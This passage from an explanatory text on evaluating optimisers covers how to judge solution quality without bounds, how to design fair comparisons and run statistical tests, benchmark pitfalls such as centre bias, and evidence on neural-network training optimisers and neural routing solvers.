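|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Conversely, if n runs all agree, the user can be 95% confident that each run had less than about a 3/n chance of finding something better. This approximation is accurate only with at least a few dozen runs. With three runs, the exact upper limit is 63%, so their agreement rules out very little.

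Even many runs of a heuristic show only what it has a reasonable chance of finding within its budget. Queiroga and colleagues ran each heuristic 50 times on X-n256-k16, an X-set instance with 255 customers. All 50 runs of FILO and all 50 runs of its successor, FILO2, returned a distance of 18,880, which was also the best result from two other programs. HGS-CVRP found a solution of 18,839, and its average was 18,839.9, so it reached that distance in nearly every run. FILO's 50 identical results supported the claim that it finds a better solution in fewer than about 6% of its ten-minute runs, but they were no evidence about what HGS-CVRP would find.

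When methods that search in different ways agree, that is stronger evidence that a solution is near-optimal than when runs of one method with different random seeds agree. Similar methods may get stuck in the same local optimum.

When runs end at different solutions, the Good–Turing estimate from statistics gives the chance that the next run will find a new one. This is roughly the number of solutions found exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 20 of 50 runs each ended at a solution that no other run found, the next run has about a 40% chance of finding another new solution. It may not be better than the best so far, but the search has clearly not found all the solutions at which it can stop.

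### Estimating the optimum from the spread of results

Extreme-value methods use the distribution of results to estimate the optimum itself. They rest on a theorem that Fisher and Tippett published in 1928. Under mild conditions, the smallest of a large group of random numbers with a lower limit a approximately follows a Weibull distribution. In this distribution, the probability of a value of at most z is 1 − exp(−((z − a)/b)^c), where b measures the spread and c the shape. If the numbers are the objective values of solutions to a minimisation problem, a should be the optimum.

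In practice, each run supplies one such minimum, because a run that ends at a local optimum has compared many solutions. Rardin and Uzsoy give a simple formula for estimating a from the best, second-best and worst of n results. If d is the distance from the best result to the second best, and D is the distance from the best to the worst, the formula amounts to

estimated optimum = best result − d²/(D − 2d).

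If ten runs return routes of 1,012, 1,015, 1,019, 1,022, 1,026, 1,030, 1,034, 1,041, 1,049 and 1,060 kilometres, then d is 3, D is 48 and the estimate is 1,012 − 9/42, or about 1,011.8. The same method gives a lower confidence limit. About 63% of results should lie within b of the optimum, so b is roughly the seventh of the ten results minus the estimate, or 22.2. Subtracting b from the estimate gives a limit of about 990. In theory, the optimum lies above this limit with probability 1 − e^(−10), or more than 99.99%.

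That probability is reliable only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution, and the objective takes so many different values that it is almost continuous. Each run's result must also be the best of a very large group, large enough to represent the lowest values and not just the typical ones.

An example that Rardin and Uzsoy use for another purpose shows how badly the last assumption can fail. It has 5,000 cities, with a random distance between 0 and 20 for every pair. A random tour has an average length of 50,000 with a standard deviation of about 408. They wrongly conclude that almost any random guess would be a good solution. Always moving to the nearest unvisited city gives a tour of about 172 on average, because when k cities remain, the nearest is on average only 20/(k + 1) away. The best of a million random tours would be about 48,000 long. An estimate from several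 such groups would usually be slightly below 48,000, although the optimum is below 172. This is one reason to use local optima rather than random solutions, though local optima can also cluster far from the best one.

The formula is also weak when the two best runs tie, because d is then zero and the estimate equals the best result, whatever the other runs returned. Rardin and Uzsoy tested the estimator on 240 scheduling instances where the objective was the lateness of the latest job. For many instances the estimate was close to the best-known solution, but for many others it was worse than a solution that one of their methods had already found. They suspect the cause is that many schedules have exactly the same lateness. Such ties would make the estimate equal to the best of the runs used, so a better solution from another method would prove it wrong. In published tests on other problems,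 the estimates were good for travelling salesman instances but less satisfactory for quadratic assignment.

An extreme-value estimate is therefore not a bound and can't be used to calculate a proven gap. It is most useful as a warning. An estimate well below the best result is a reason to keep searching, but one close to it is little reassurance.

### Five searches that agreed on 0.3521

Methods can agree and still all be far from the optimum, as happened with an uncertainty inequality in mathematics. The inequality limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. Take a function f that is symmetric around zero, with neither f nor its transform positive at zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. The task is to minimise the product of A(f) and the same distance for the transform. Any suitable function gives an upper limit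 on the smallest possible product, just as any feasible route gives an upper limit on the shortest distance.

The 2016 paper *Hermite polynomials, linear flows on the torus, and an uncertainty principle for roots* proved such a limit with an explicit function, a bell curve multiplied by a sum of standard polynomials. AlphaEvolve searched functions of the same form by choosing three coefficients, and lowered the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

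Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, then gave the same task to ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program-evolution system, and to two baselines, each with a budget of 20 dollars. One baseline asked a language model for programs independently and kept the best. The other asked in batches and included a few randomly chosen earlier programs in the prompt. All three methods reached 0.3521. OpenEvolve also reached 0.3521, although it used OpenAI's language models while the others used Google's.

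Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation by allowing eight polynomial terms instead of four and rescaling the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482, again with a budget of 20 dollars each. The new formulation improved the result about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

The methods that agreed earlier were probably right about the problem they were given. With only three coefficients to choose, 0.3521 may well be the best possible value, and any competent search would find it. But every four-term function is also an eight-term function with four terms equal to zero, so the best solution in the larger space is at least as good as the best in the smaller one. If it is better, no number of runs in the smaller space could have found it.

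The second agreement, at 0.3482, was no more reliable. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* notes that mathematicians had already reached 0.32831 with a different family of polynomials, and that a value of 0.3102 has been announced. The agreed value is 12% above the announced one, and a search of the literature would have been more informative than extra runs. There was a proven lower limit of 0.2025, but it left a gap of 42% for the 0.3521 solution, which was too wide to indicate where the optimum lay.

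AlphaEvolve's later results with the other family show that a plateau can mislead even when the search space grows. Functions in that family touch zero without crossing it at a chosen number of points. Increasing this number from six to ten lowered the result only from 0.32831 to 0.32784, which looks like convergence, but eleven points gave 0.32423 and twelve gave 0.32159.

All these formulations search only functions that equal their own Fourier transform. This restriction was harmless because the best possible value is the same without it, according to *Fourier inequalities and sign uncertainty* (2025). The loss came from using too few polynomial terms. According to the same paper, the optimal function is known only in 12 dimensions, so a team could test a comparable formulation there first. If the formulation fell well short of the known optimum, the team would have reason to distrust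 it in one dimension, no matter how many runs agreed.

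## Comparing two optimisers by experiment

Even without a bound on a solution's quality, an experiment can show whether another optimiser finds a better one, but only for the instances, budget and tuning it used. In the routing tests, HGS-CVRP led with 100 customers but fell behind with 1,000 or more. Changing the budget or the tuning can also reverse a ranking.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a delivery firm wants to know whether method A is better than method B for planning its routes. A sound comparison has seven steps:

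1. Write down what "better" means before running anything, for example shorter routes after ten minutes on the firm's own computer, on days with 200 to 400 customers.
2. Collect instances that represent this use, and keep a separate group for tuning.
3. Add a simple baseline and the strongest established method to the list of rivals.
4. Give every method the same budget per run and the same tuning effort.
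5. Run every method on the same instances, with several random seeds for each.
6. Compute the measure chosen in step 1, check whether luck could explain the difference, and state how large it is.
7. Report every run, including the failures, and every setting tried.

The number of runs grows quickly as more factors are tested. In Rardin and Uzsoy's example, a genetic algorithm for designing networks is tested on instances with eight characteristics, each set high or low, which gives 256 combinations. With three instances of each, eight versions of the algorithm and five seeds, the total is 30,720 runs, or three weeks of computing at a minute per run. They recommend a small pilot study, which often shows that some characteristics hardly matter. The pilot should use different instances from the main experiment, because an algorithm tuned on the test instances may do well only on those.

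Simple baselines matter because elaborate methods do not always beat them. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Iterative and Evolutionary Function Optimization Heuristics* (Baluja, 1995) tested seven methods on 27 problems, including scheduling, knapsack and travelling salesman problems. The genetic algorithms found no better final answers than simpler heuristics. Gideoni and colleagues' baselines did similarly well against program evolution.

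Equal tuning is the hardest condition to meet. If a researcher spends months tuning a new method but runs its rival with default settings, the comparison favours the new method. Hooker (1995), in *Testing Heuristics*, doubted that using defaults for both methods could solve the problem, because no developer chooses defaults that do badly on the accepted benchmarks. A practical rule is to allow each method the same number of tuning runs and to publish that number. This is not perfectly fair, since a method with seven settings needs more runs than one with three, but anyone using that method would also need the extra runs.

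### Fixed budgets, fixed targets and failed runs

*No Free Lunch. Empirical comparisons of stochastic optimization algorithms* (Pošík, 2022) distinguishes two basic ways to compare optimisers. A *fixed-budget* comparison stops every run after the same time and compares the solutions, which suits a firm whose vans must leave at a set hour. A *fixed-target* comparison runs each method until it reaches a set quality and compares the times, which suits someone configuring a factory with no deadline. Either ranking can change with the budget or target, because some methods improve quickly and then stall. Reporting results for several budgets or targets keeps one lucky choice from misleading readers.

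Fixed-target results are easier to interpret. "Half the time" has a plain meaning, whereas "twice as good" depends on where the objective's zero lies.

Time can be measured in seconds or in evaluations. Pošík prefers evaluations, because seconds depend on the machine, the programming language and how efficiently the code is written. But counting evaluations leaves out the time the optimiser spends on its own computing. Suppose optimiser A needs 1,000 evaluations and 10 milliseconds of its own computing for each, while optimiser B needs 2,000 evaluations and 0.1 milliseconds for each. If an evaluation takes one millisecond, A needs 11 seconds and B only 2.2. If an evaluation takes a minute, A finishes in about half the time B needs.

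Runs that never reach the target make it harder to average the number of evaluations needed to reach it. Researchers usually report the *expected running time* instead, which is the total number of evaluations in all runs divided by the number of successful runs. Suppose A and B each have ten runs with a limit of 10,000 evaluations per run.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 4 | 10 |
| Mean evaluations per successful run | 2,000 | 9,000 |
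| Evaluations in successful runs | 8,000 | 90,000 |
| Evaluations in failed runs | 60,000 | 0 |
| Total evaluations | 68,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected running time | 17,000 | 9,000 |

If the report drops the failures, A looks more than four times as fast. But a user who wants a solution must restart A whenever it fails. At a success rate of 40%, A fails an average of 1.5 times before each success, so the expected total is 1.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 17,000 evaluations.

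The limit of 10,000 evaluations also affects the result. If all four of A's successes came within 3,000 evaluations, a user could restart A after 3,000. The six failures would then use 18,000 evaluations instead of 60,000, and the expected running time would be 26,000/4 = 6,500, which is lower than B's. The team would need fresh runs to confirm this, because it would have chosen the new limit after seeing the results.

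Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of A's success rate. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74% (a 95% interval). With the other figures unchanged, A's expected running time could then be anywhere from about 5,600 to 74,000 evaluations, a range that includes B's 9,000. The experiment does support the narrower claim that B is more reliable within 10,000 evaluations, since a difference this large would have a probability of about 1% if the true success rates were equal (Fisher's exact test). More runs are needed to show that B also uses fewer evaluations on average when failed runs are restarted.

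### Results over many instances

An average over many instances can hide a lot, because one slow instance may outweigh all the others. Dolan and Moré introduced *performance profiles* in 2002 to avoid this. On each instance, a profile compares every method's time with the fastest method's. It then shows, for each factor τ, the share of instances a method solved within τ times the fastest time. Suppose two methods have these times in seconds:

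| Instance | A | B | A ÷ fastest | B ÷ fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 4 | failed | 90 | never | 1 |

At τ = 1 both profiles are at 50%, since each method was fastest twice. At τ = 2, A's profile is at 75% and B's is at 100%. The left end of a profile shows how often a method is fastest, and the right end shows how often it solves the instance at all. There is no need to invent a time for a failure, because it never counts as solved.

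The area under the curve summarises a profile as one score. Up to τ = 4, the average height is 0.69 for A and 0.90 for B. But these scores depend on which other methods are compared. If a third method solved instance 3 in 20 seconds, A's ratio there would rise from 1.67 to 5, beyond the limit of 4, and A's score would fall although A had not changed.

For continuous variables, the most established test suite is BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking), part of a software platform called COCO. It has 24 functions in five groups, from smooth bowls to rugged landscapes with many misleading local optima. Each function has several versions with the optimum in different places, and is usually tested in 2 to 40 dimensions. COCO records how many evaluations each run needs to reach a series of increasingly precise targets, then reports expected running times and the share of targets reached within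 each budget. Because the functions have known properties, a user can see, for example, that a method is good at narrow valleys but poor at rugged landscapes. The functions are artificial, though, and few real problems resemble any one of them.

### Could the difference be luck?

A statistical test can help judge whether two optimisers' results on one instance differ by more than chance. The t-test assumes that both sets of results follow bell curves with the same spread, which Pošík notes almost never holds for solution quality. The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the results, so it can include failed runs by ranking them behind all the successful ones.

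In the example with ten runs each, suppose A's four successes were all faster than any of B's. If we pair every run of A with every run of B, A wins 40 of the 100 pairs and B wins 60. Under the Mann–Whitney test, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven is about 0.45, so the split is not clear evidence of a difference. This does not contradict Fisher's test, which compares how often each method succeeds. The Mann–Whitney test measures which method tends to win a pairing, and each run of A either beats every run of B or fails.

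When a claim is about a kind of problem, the sample size is the number of instances, so running fifty seeds on each of three instances still gives a sample of three. The usual approach is to average the results over seeds for each method on each instance, then compare the two methods instance by instance. This removes the effect of differences in difficulty between instances, which are often much larger than the differences between methods. Rardin and Uzsoy recommend running all methods on the same instances for this reason.

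The Wilcoxon signed-rank test suits such pairs. Suppose A's gap minus B's gap on eight instances is −0.9, −0.8, −0.6, −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. The test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that favour B. Only +0.1 favours B, and it is the smallest difference, so the sum is 1. If each sign were equally likely to be plus or minus, only 2 of the 256 possible patterns would give a sum of 1 or less, and counting both directions gives a probability of 4/256, or 1.6%. A test that counted only wins, seven against one, would give 7%. With five instances, even five wins give 6.3%, so no result on so few instances can fall below the usual 5% threshold.

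Comparing more methods creates more chances for a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Researchers often use the Friedman test to check whether any of the methods differ, then compare pairs with stricter thresholds, such as those set by Holm's correction. With enough instances, even an unimportant gap of 0.01% can be statistically significant, so the report should also state the typical size of the difference.

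### Why a race explains little

Even a fair contest between two optimisers shows only which program won. The programs differ in many ways at once, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. Hooker argued that most research on heuristics had become a series of such contests. The benchmarks are also biased, because researchers publish test problems along with algorithms that solve them well, and later algorithms must do well on the same problems to get published.

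Hooker's alternative is a controlled experiment that changes one thing. One example tested programs for problems like 3-SAT, in which true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions. These programs pick a variable, try both values and repeat, and their performance depends heavily on the rule for picking the variable. One explanation was that good rules lead to cases that are more likely to have a solution. Another was that they simplify the remaining conditions most. Researchers put different rules into the same plain program and compared the results with what each explanation predicted. The results contradicted the first explanation and supported the second. The programs were slower than the best published ones, so they would have lost a comparison based on speed.

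Hooker accepted races for development, where the aim is a fast program for a particular use. The delivery firm has that aim, so it can pick the winner. A researcher who claims that a new idea caused the improvement has to run the program again with only that idea removed.

### Optima in the middle

Some test functions make poor algorithms look excellent. A widely used set of 13 functions places most of the minima at or near zero in every coordinate, which is also the centre of the search range. A rule that halves every coordinate whenever this improves the score can only move towards zero. Starting from 100, it gets within a hundred-millionth of a minimum at zero in 34 steps. If the minimum is at 20 instead, the rule goes from 100 to 50 to 25 and stops, because 12.5 is further from 20 than 25 is.

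Kůdela (2022) drew attention to this flaw, known as *centre bias*, in *A critical problem in benchmarking and analysis of evolutionary computation methods*. Kůdela's follow-up, *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use* (2023), tested 90 published methods for it. Each method ran 20 times on each of 13 functions in 30 dimensions, with at most 50,000 evaluations per run. Kůdela then moved every function by 10% of the search range and repeated the runs. An unbiased method should do about equally well both times. For each method, Kůdela divided the error after the move by the error before it, took the geometric mean of these ratios over the 13 functions, and counted the method as biased if the result exceeded 10.

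| Method | Year | Error after the move ÷ error before |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 1994 | 1.02 |
| Differential evolution | 1997 | 0.97 |
| Grey wolf optimizer | 2014 | 889,000 |
| Runge Kutta optimizer | 2021 | 73,600 |
| Arithmetic optimization algorithm | 2021 | 10 billion |

Of the 90 methods, 47 were biased, and the earliest of these dates from 2012. The threshold of 10 for bias is somewhat arbitrary, but 41 of the 47 exceeded 100.

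Centre bias can reverse a ranking. Before the functions were moved, the Runge Kutta optimizer had a lower error than L-SHADE, a strong variant of differential evolution, on six functions, tied on four and lost on three. After the move, it lost on all 13. The paper's title overstates this evidence, though, because the Runge Kutta optimizer still beat standard differential evolution on 11 of the 13 moved functions. Centre bias invalidates the original comparisons, but it does not show that a method is useless.

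The remedy is to move the optimum away from the centre and put it in a different place in each version of a function, as BBOB does. A user can check any optimiser the same way by adding a constant to every variable.

### Old methods under new names

Many of the methods in that test are named after animals. Kůdela cites a catalogue of more than 250 methods described as inspired by natural processes, and an open letter in which researchers complained of useless metaphors, lack of novelty, poor experiments and publication in off-topic journals. In *The paradox of success in evolutionary and bioinspired optimization*, Molina, Del Ser and colleagues also list inadequate benchmarking among the field's central problems.

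The charge of relabelling rests on comparing the procedures line by line. Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle compared the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms in this way in 2020 and concluded that all three are variants of particle swarm optimisation, a 1995 method in which candidate solutions move towards good positions that they or others have found. The "wolves" in the grey wolf algorithm are candidates that move towards the three best ones.

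The best-documented debate is about harmony search, a method modelled on musicians. Weyland argued in 2010 that it is a special case of an evolution strategy from the 1970s.

| Harmony search (2001) | Evolution strategy with one child per step |
|---|---|
| Keep a memory of several harmonies | Keep a population of several parents |
| Take each note from a random harmony in memory | Take each variable from a random parent |
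| Sometimes adjust the pitch slightly | Mutate the variable slightly |
| Replace the worst harmony if the new one is better | Replace the worst parent if the child is better |

Zong Woo Geem, one of the inventors of harmony search, rejected the equivalence in a reply that year, and again with two colleagues in 2016. The table leaves out that harmony search sometimes draws a note completely at random, but an evolution strategy can do the same with a suitable mutation rule. Weyland has the stronger case on the structure of the procedure.

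Harmony search may still work well, and Kůdela's test found no centre bias in it (a ratio of 1.00). But if the two methods are nearly the same, an experiment in which one beats the other mostly compares their settings. Dropping the metaphor does not guarantee good experiments. The paper that introduced the Runge Kutta optimizer presented it as a metaphor-free alternative and criticised the biased testing of other methods.

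### How much tuning changes the ranking

The same problems arise with the algorithms that train neural networks, although their test tasks are more realistic. Most developers use AdamW or a close variant. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope, and uses them to set each weight's step size. Newer methods such as Shampoo, SOAP and Muon treat each layer's weights as a matrix and adjust whole rows and columns together. All of these algorithms have *hyperparameters*, settings the user must choose, such as the learning rate.

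Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that many papers had compared their new method with a badly tuned AdamW. Researchers often copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, the speed-up many papers had claimed for their new methods. Copying one method's settings to another is also unfair, because the best settings can differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a related method.

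Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, measured the effect of tuning directly. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers on nine training tasks. The score is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach a target, averaged over the tasks. A run that would need more than twice the limit scores zero.

| Optimiser | Best settings for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Median of the 100 settings |
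|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 0 |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 0 |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 0.43 |

Muon is best for a user who can tune for each task, and NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, is best for a user who needs one setting for everything. DiLoCo seems safest for a user who can hardly tune, but its search ranges were much narrower. Its learning rates spanned a factor of about 3, compared with 500 for NAdamW, so its good median may reflect how much the researchers already knew about where to look.

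### The AlgoPerf competition

*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf to make such comparisons fair. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, which drew 18 entries from 10 teams. The eight tasks included image classification, speech recognition and translation. Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the network. The organisers ran every entry on identical hardware and measured how long it took to reach a target score on data not used for training.

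The competition had two sets of rules for tuning. In the first, each entrant supplied either ranges of settings or a list of five settings. The organisers ran five settings per task and counted the fastest result, then repeated this with five different seeds and took the median. In the second, entrants could do no outside tuning, and any tuning during the run counted towards its time. A run that did not reach the target within the limit was given an infinite time. Each entry also had to train slightly altered versions of some tasks, which discouraged tuning to the known ones. The final score was the area under a performance profile up to τ = 4.

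Distributed Shampoo won under the first set of rules and was on average about 28% faster than the NAdamW baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won under the second and was about 8% faster than its baseline. Distributed Shampoo was fastest on only two of the eight tasks, but won because it rarely failed. When the organisers removed one task at a time, the winner changed in only one case.

For the average speed-ups, the organisers treated a failed run as if it had finished exactly at the time limit, which favours methods that fail. An entry called CASPR Adaptive had a valid time on only four of the eight tasks and still came third by average speed-up. It also affected the scores of other entries, because it was so fast on a task with molecular data that several rivals took more than four times as long and lost their credit for that task.

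Timing in seconds required a lot of engineering. The same task could run up to 60% slower in one software framework than in another until the organisers fixed the implementations. Scoring all the entries took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors. The entries and training logs are public on MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* results page, so others can recompute the scores under different rules.

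Each of the 13 entries in the 2026 round had to use one fixed setting for all nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. The organisers then recalculated the ranking with targets 10% easier to reach.

| Entry | Rank with the official targets | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW (PyTorch, version 2) | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix with a very long warm-up | 2 | 7 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 |
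| AdEMAMix | 12 | 2 |

A leaderboard can credit an idea that was barely used. The second-place entry, listed as AdEMAMix, behaved like a well-tuned AdamW because AdEMAMix's special feature had little influence. The feature switches on gradually over 500,000 steps, but the benchmark's guideline lengths for the tasks are only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps.

The organisers also ran the kind of controlled experiment that Hooker recommended. Two versions of Muon scored 0.28 and 0.42. Changing the software framework added 0.01 to the lower score, and spreading the computation better over the processors added another 0.02. Changing the hyperparameters added 0.11, so most of the difference between the two versions came from tuning.

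### Training language models

When Wen and colleagues tuned 11 optimisers thoroughly, the advantages over AdamW shrank. They measured speed-up by how much more data AdamW would need to reach the same loss. The best methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of about 130 million weights, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models of 1.2 billion. On the larger models, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better results on tests of reading and reasoning, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and Muon 67.0%. Muon was best for shorter training, but SOAP and Kron overtook it when the models trained on eight times as much data. Loss curves also crossed late in training, so comparing unfinished runs could give the wrong winner.

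*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) instead ranked AdEMAMix and a method called MARS ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. The most thoroughly tuned experiments in the 2025 study used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy slopes, and AdEMAMix and MARS are designed to average out noise.

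Wen and colleagues fitted a trend to 16 runs and predicted that Muon would perform slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights. In the later *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion weights at NVIDIA and found that Muon and SOAP consistently reached a lower loss than AdamW. The advantage was largest with batches of tens of millions of tokens, where AdamW became unstable. Both results may be right, since the NVIDIA batches were far larger and most of the NVIDIA models use only some of their weights for each token.

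In the NVIDIA comparison, the team chose learning rates that make the average update equally large for each method, instead of tuning each method separately. This takes much less compute at this scale, but it doesn't guarantee that every method gets its best setting. In the test with 72 billion weights, Muon also used twice AdamW's batch size and a different schedule for increasing it. Muon scored higher on coding (63.5 against 59.0) and lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0), but we can't tell how much of either difference came from Muon. In a cleaner test on a model with 30 billion weights, which kept the batch size equal, Muon scored 82.5 against 79.7 in mathematics and the two tied in coding. Other developers have also adopted Muon, and NVIDIA names Kimi K2 and GLM-5 among the models trained with it.

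Comparisons by steps or tokens also leave out the time each step takes. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that Muon and SOAP reached a loss 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of steps. But each pass through the data took 1.45 times as long with Muon as with AdamW, and 1.72 times as long with SOAP, so the advantage was much smaller at equal running time. This overhead depends on the implementation. Wen and colleagues counted tokens because good programming can reduce the overhead to under 10%.

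Differences between the newest methods are often no larger than the variation between runs. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) gives the final loss for models with 124 million weights as 3.370 for AdamW, 3.313 for Muon and 3.305 for SOAP, each with a spread of about 0.009 between runs. AdamW is clearly behind, since its loss is higher than Muon's by about six times the spread. Muon and SOAP differ by slightly less than the spread, so telling them apart reliably would take about 20 runs of each.

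A researcher could exploit this variation by running many seeds and reporting the best. With a spread of 0.009, the best of 20 seeds would be about 0.017 below the average, twice the difference between Muon and SOAP. Track 3 of the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Prime Intellect describes, has a rule against this. Participants keep the model and data fixed and change only the optimiser and its settings to reach a target loss in as few steps as possible. A new record counts only if the improvement is larger than random variation would explain.

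## Testing neural solvers for routing and graph problems

Weak baselines and uneven tuning also distort the evidence on neural solvers, which are networks that output tours or other solutions directly. The best come within a fraction of a percent of a strong classical heuristic on the random instances most papers use, but many do worse than simple rules that need no training on established benchmark instances.

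### How a network builds a tour

Most neural solvers for routing build a tour one city at a time:

1. The network turns each city's coordinates into a list of numbers, often 128 of them. Several layers of attention then mix the lists, so that each city's list also reflects where the other cities lie.
2. From the lists of the current city and the starting city, the network computes a score for every city still to visit.
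3. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Visited cities get a probability of zero, so the finished tour visits each city exactly once.
4. It draws the next city at random with these probabilities, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until no city is left.
5. It builds many tours in this way and keeps the shortest.

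Reinforcement learning sets the weights. Suppose the network gives each of two cities a probability of 50%, and the tour has length 10 after one choice and 12 after the other, for an average of 11. Training raises the score of choices that led to tours shorter than average and lowers the score of those that led to longer ones. If both scores start at 0 and the learning rate is 1, one averaged update moves them to 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of the better choice rises to 73%, and the average length falls to about 10.5. Real training repeats this over millions of random instances.

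Generating more solutions gives a neural solver more chances to find a good one. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) used a common method that starts one solution from every customer and repeats this for eight flipped or rotated copies of the map. Flipping or rotating the map leaves the distances unchanged but gives the network different coordinates, so it may produce a different solution. With 100 customers, this method yields 800 solutions.

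The pointer network of 2015 was the first neural routing solver, according to Ba and colleagues. It learned by imitating solutions from other methods. A 2017 successor used reinforcement learning instead, which needs no solved examples. The attention model of 2019 adopted the Transformer, the design also used in large language models, as have most later solvers that build tours step by step.

None of these steps produces a bound, because a bound would have to cover the tours that the network never drew. The probabilities don't help either, because they reflect what worked in training. If the optimal tour includes a link that the network gives a one-in-a-billion probability, 800 draws will almost certainly miss that tour.

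Some papers give a guarantee that is easy to mistake for a bound on the distance from the optimum. Rafiey, Xu and Karalias (2026), in *Self-Supervised Combinatorial Optimization with Constraints via Frank–Wolfe*, convert a network's output into a weighted mixture of feasible solutions and return the best one, which is guaranteed to be no worse than the mixture's average. If the mixture holds tours of length 100, 104 and 110 with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 103.2 and the method returns the tour of length 100. The method is useful for turning fractional output into a real tour, but the optimum could still be 99 or 60. A user who needs a bound has to compute one separately, for example with Concorde.

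### Reading a table of gaps

Ba and colleagues ran published solvers on random instances with cities spread evenly over a square, the usual kind of test. The gaps below are relative to the tours found by LKH-3, a recent version of Helsgaun's heuristic. The times are totals for all the test instances of each size.

| Solver | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 (reference) | 0%, 11 min | 0%, 5.7 min | 0%, 49 min |
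| Random insertion | 9.7%, 2 s | 13.1%, 0.5 s | 14.0%, 5 s |
| BQ, one tour | 0.35%, 68 s | 2.29%, 71 s | not reported |
| ICAM, eight copies of the map | 0.15%, 45 s | 1.65%, 3.9 min | not reported |
| DRHG | 0.0003%, 7.1 h | 0.42%, 3.9 h | 1.80%, 1.1 h |
| GenSCO | 0.0003%, 2.0 min | 0.033%, 6.8 min | not reported |

Random insertion takes the cities in random order and puts each where it lengthens the tour least. BQ and ICAM build tours step by step. DRHG starts with a complete tour and repeatedly rebuilds parts of it. GenSCO also improves complete tours, then finishes with 2-opt, a classical procedure that removes two links and reconnects the two pieces the other way.

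LKH-3 has a gap of zero only because its own tours are the reference, and those tours are not proven optimal. GenSCO's 0.0003% gap is therefore a distance from another heuristic's tours. Exact solvers can prove the optimum for 100 cities, and often for 1,000, so a heuristic reference is unnecessary in those cases. A negative gap in such a table would mean only that the solver had found a better tour than the reference, which may not be optimal.

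Running time matters as much as the gap. With 1,000 cities, DRHG took about 40 times as long as LKH-3 to produce slightly worse tours. The networks also ran on a graphics processor, while LKH-3 runs on ordinary processor cores, so equal times need not mean equal computing resources. Poor settings can also worsen the classical solver's results. When Ba and colleagues shortened the opening phase of LKH-3's search on instances with 10,000 to 100,000 cities, the solver's average gap fell from 0.08% to 0.05%, and it reached its best tour in 10,800 seconds instead of 14,600.

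BQ's gap is almost seven times as large at 1,000 cities as at 100, and ICAM's is 11 times as large. Both networks were tested on larger instances than they had trained on. When a square holds ten times as many cities, neighbouring cities are about three times closer together, so the network has to choose between distances that were rare in training. Other papers train a separate network for each size, which gives lower gaps but doesn't show how well one network handles a new size. Readers therefore need to check which kind of test a table reports.

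The test instances can also resemble the training data too closely. Ba and colleagues ran the same solvers on 228 established benchmark instances, including national maps, circuit layouts and clustered cities, and measured how far the solvers' solutions were from the best known.

| Solver | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 228 |
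| Random insertion | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 228 |
| DRHG | 0.10% | 1.46% | 4.46% | 228 |
| L2R | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 228 |
| ICAM | 6.5% | 16.6% | 21.3% | 197 |
| BQ | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% | 164 |
| GenSCO | 14.6% | 35.5% | 35.2% | 197 |

With 1,000 cities or more, ICAM, BQ and GenSCO were worse than random insertion. Ba and colleagues also switched off extras for this test, such as ICAM's eight copies of the map and GenSCO's 2-opt, so the new instances don't explain all of the drop for those two solvers. BQ is a cleaner case because it built a single tour in both tests. Its average gap rose from 0.35% on random instances with 100 cities to 5% on the new instances with fewer than 1,000.

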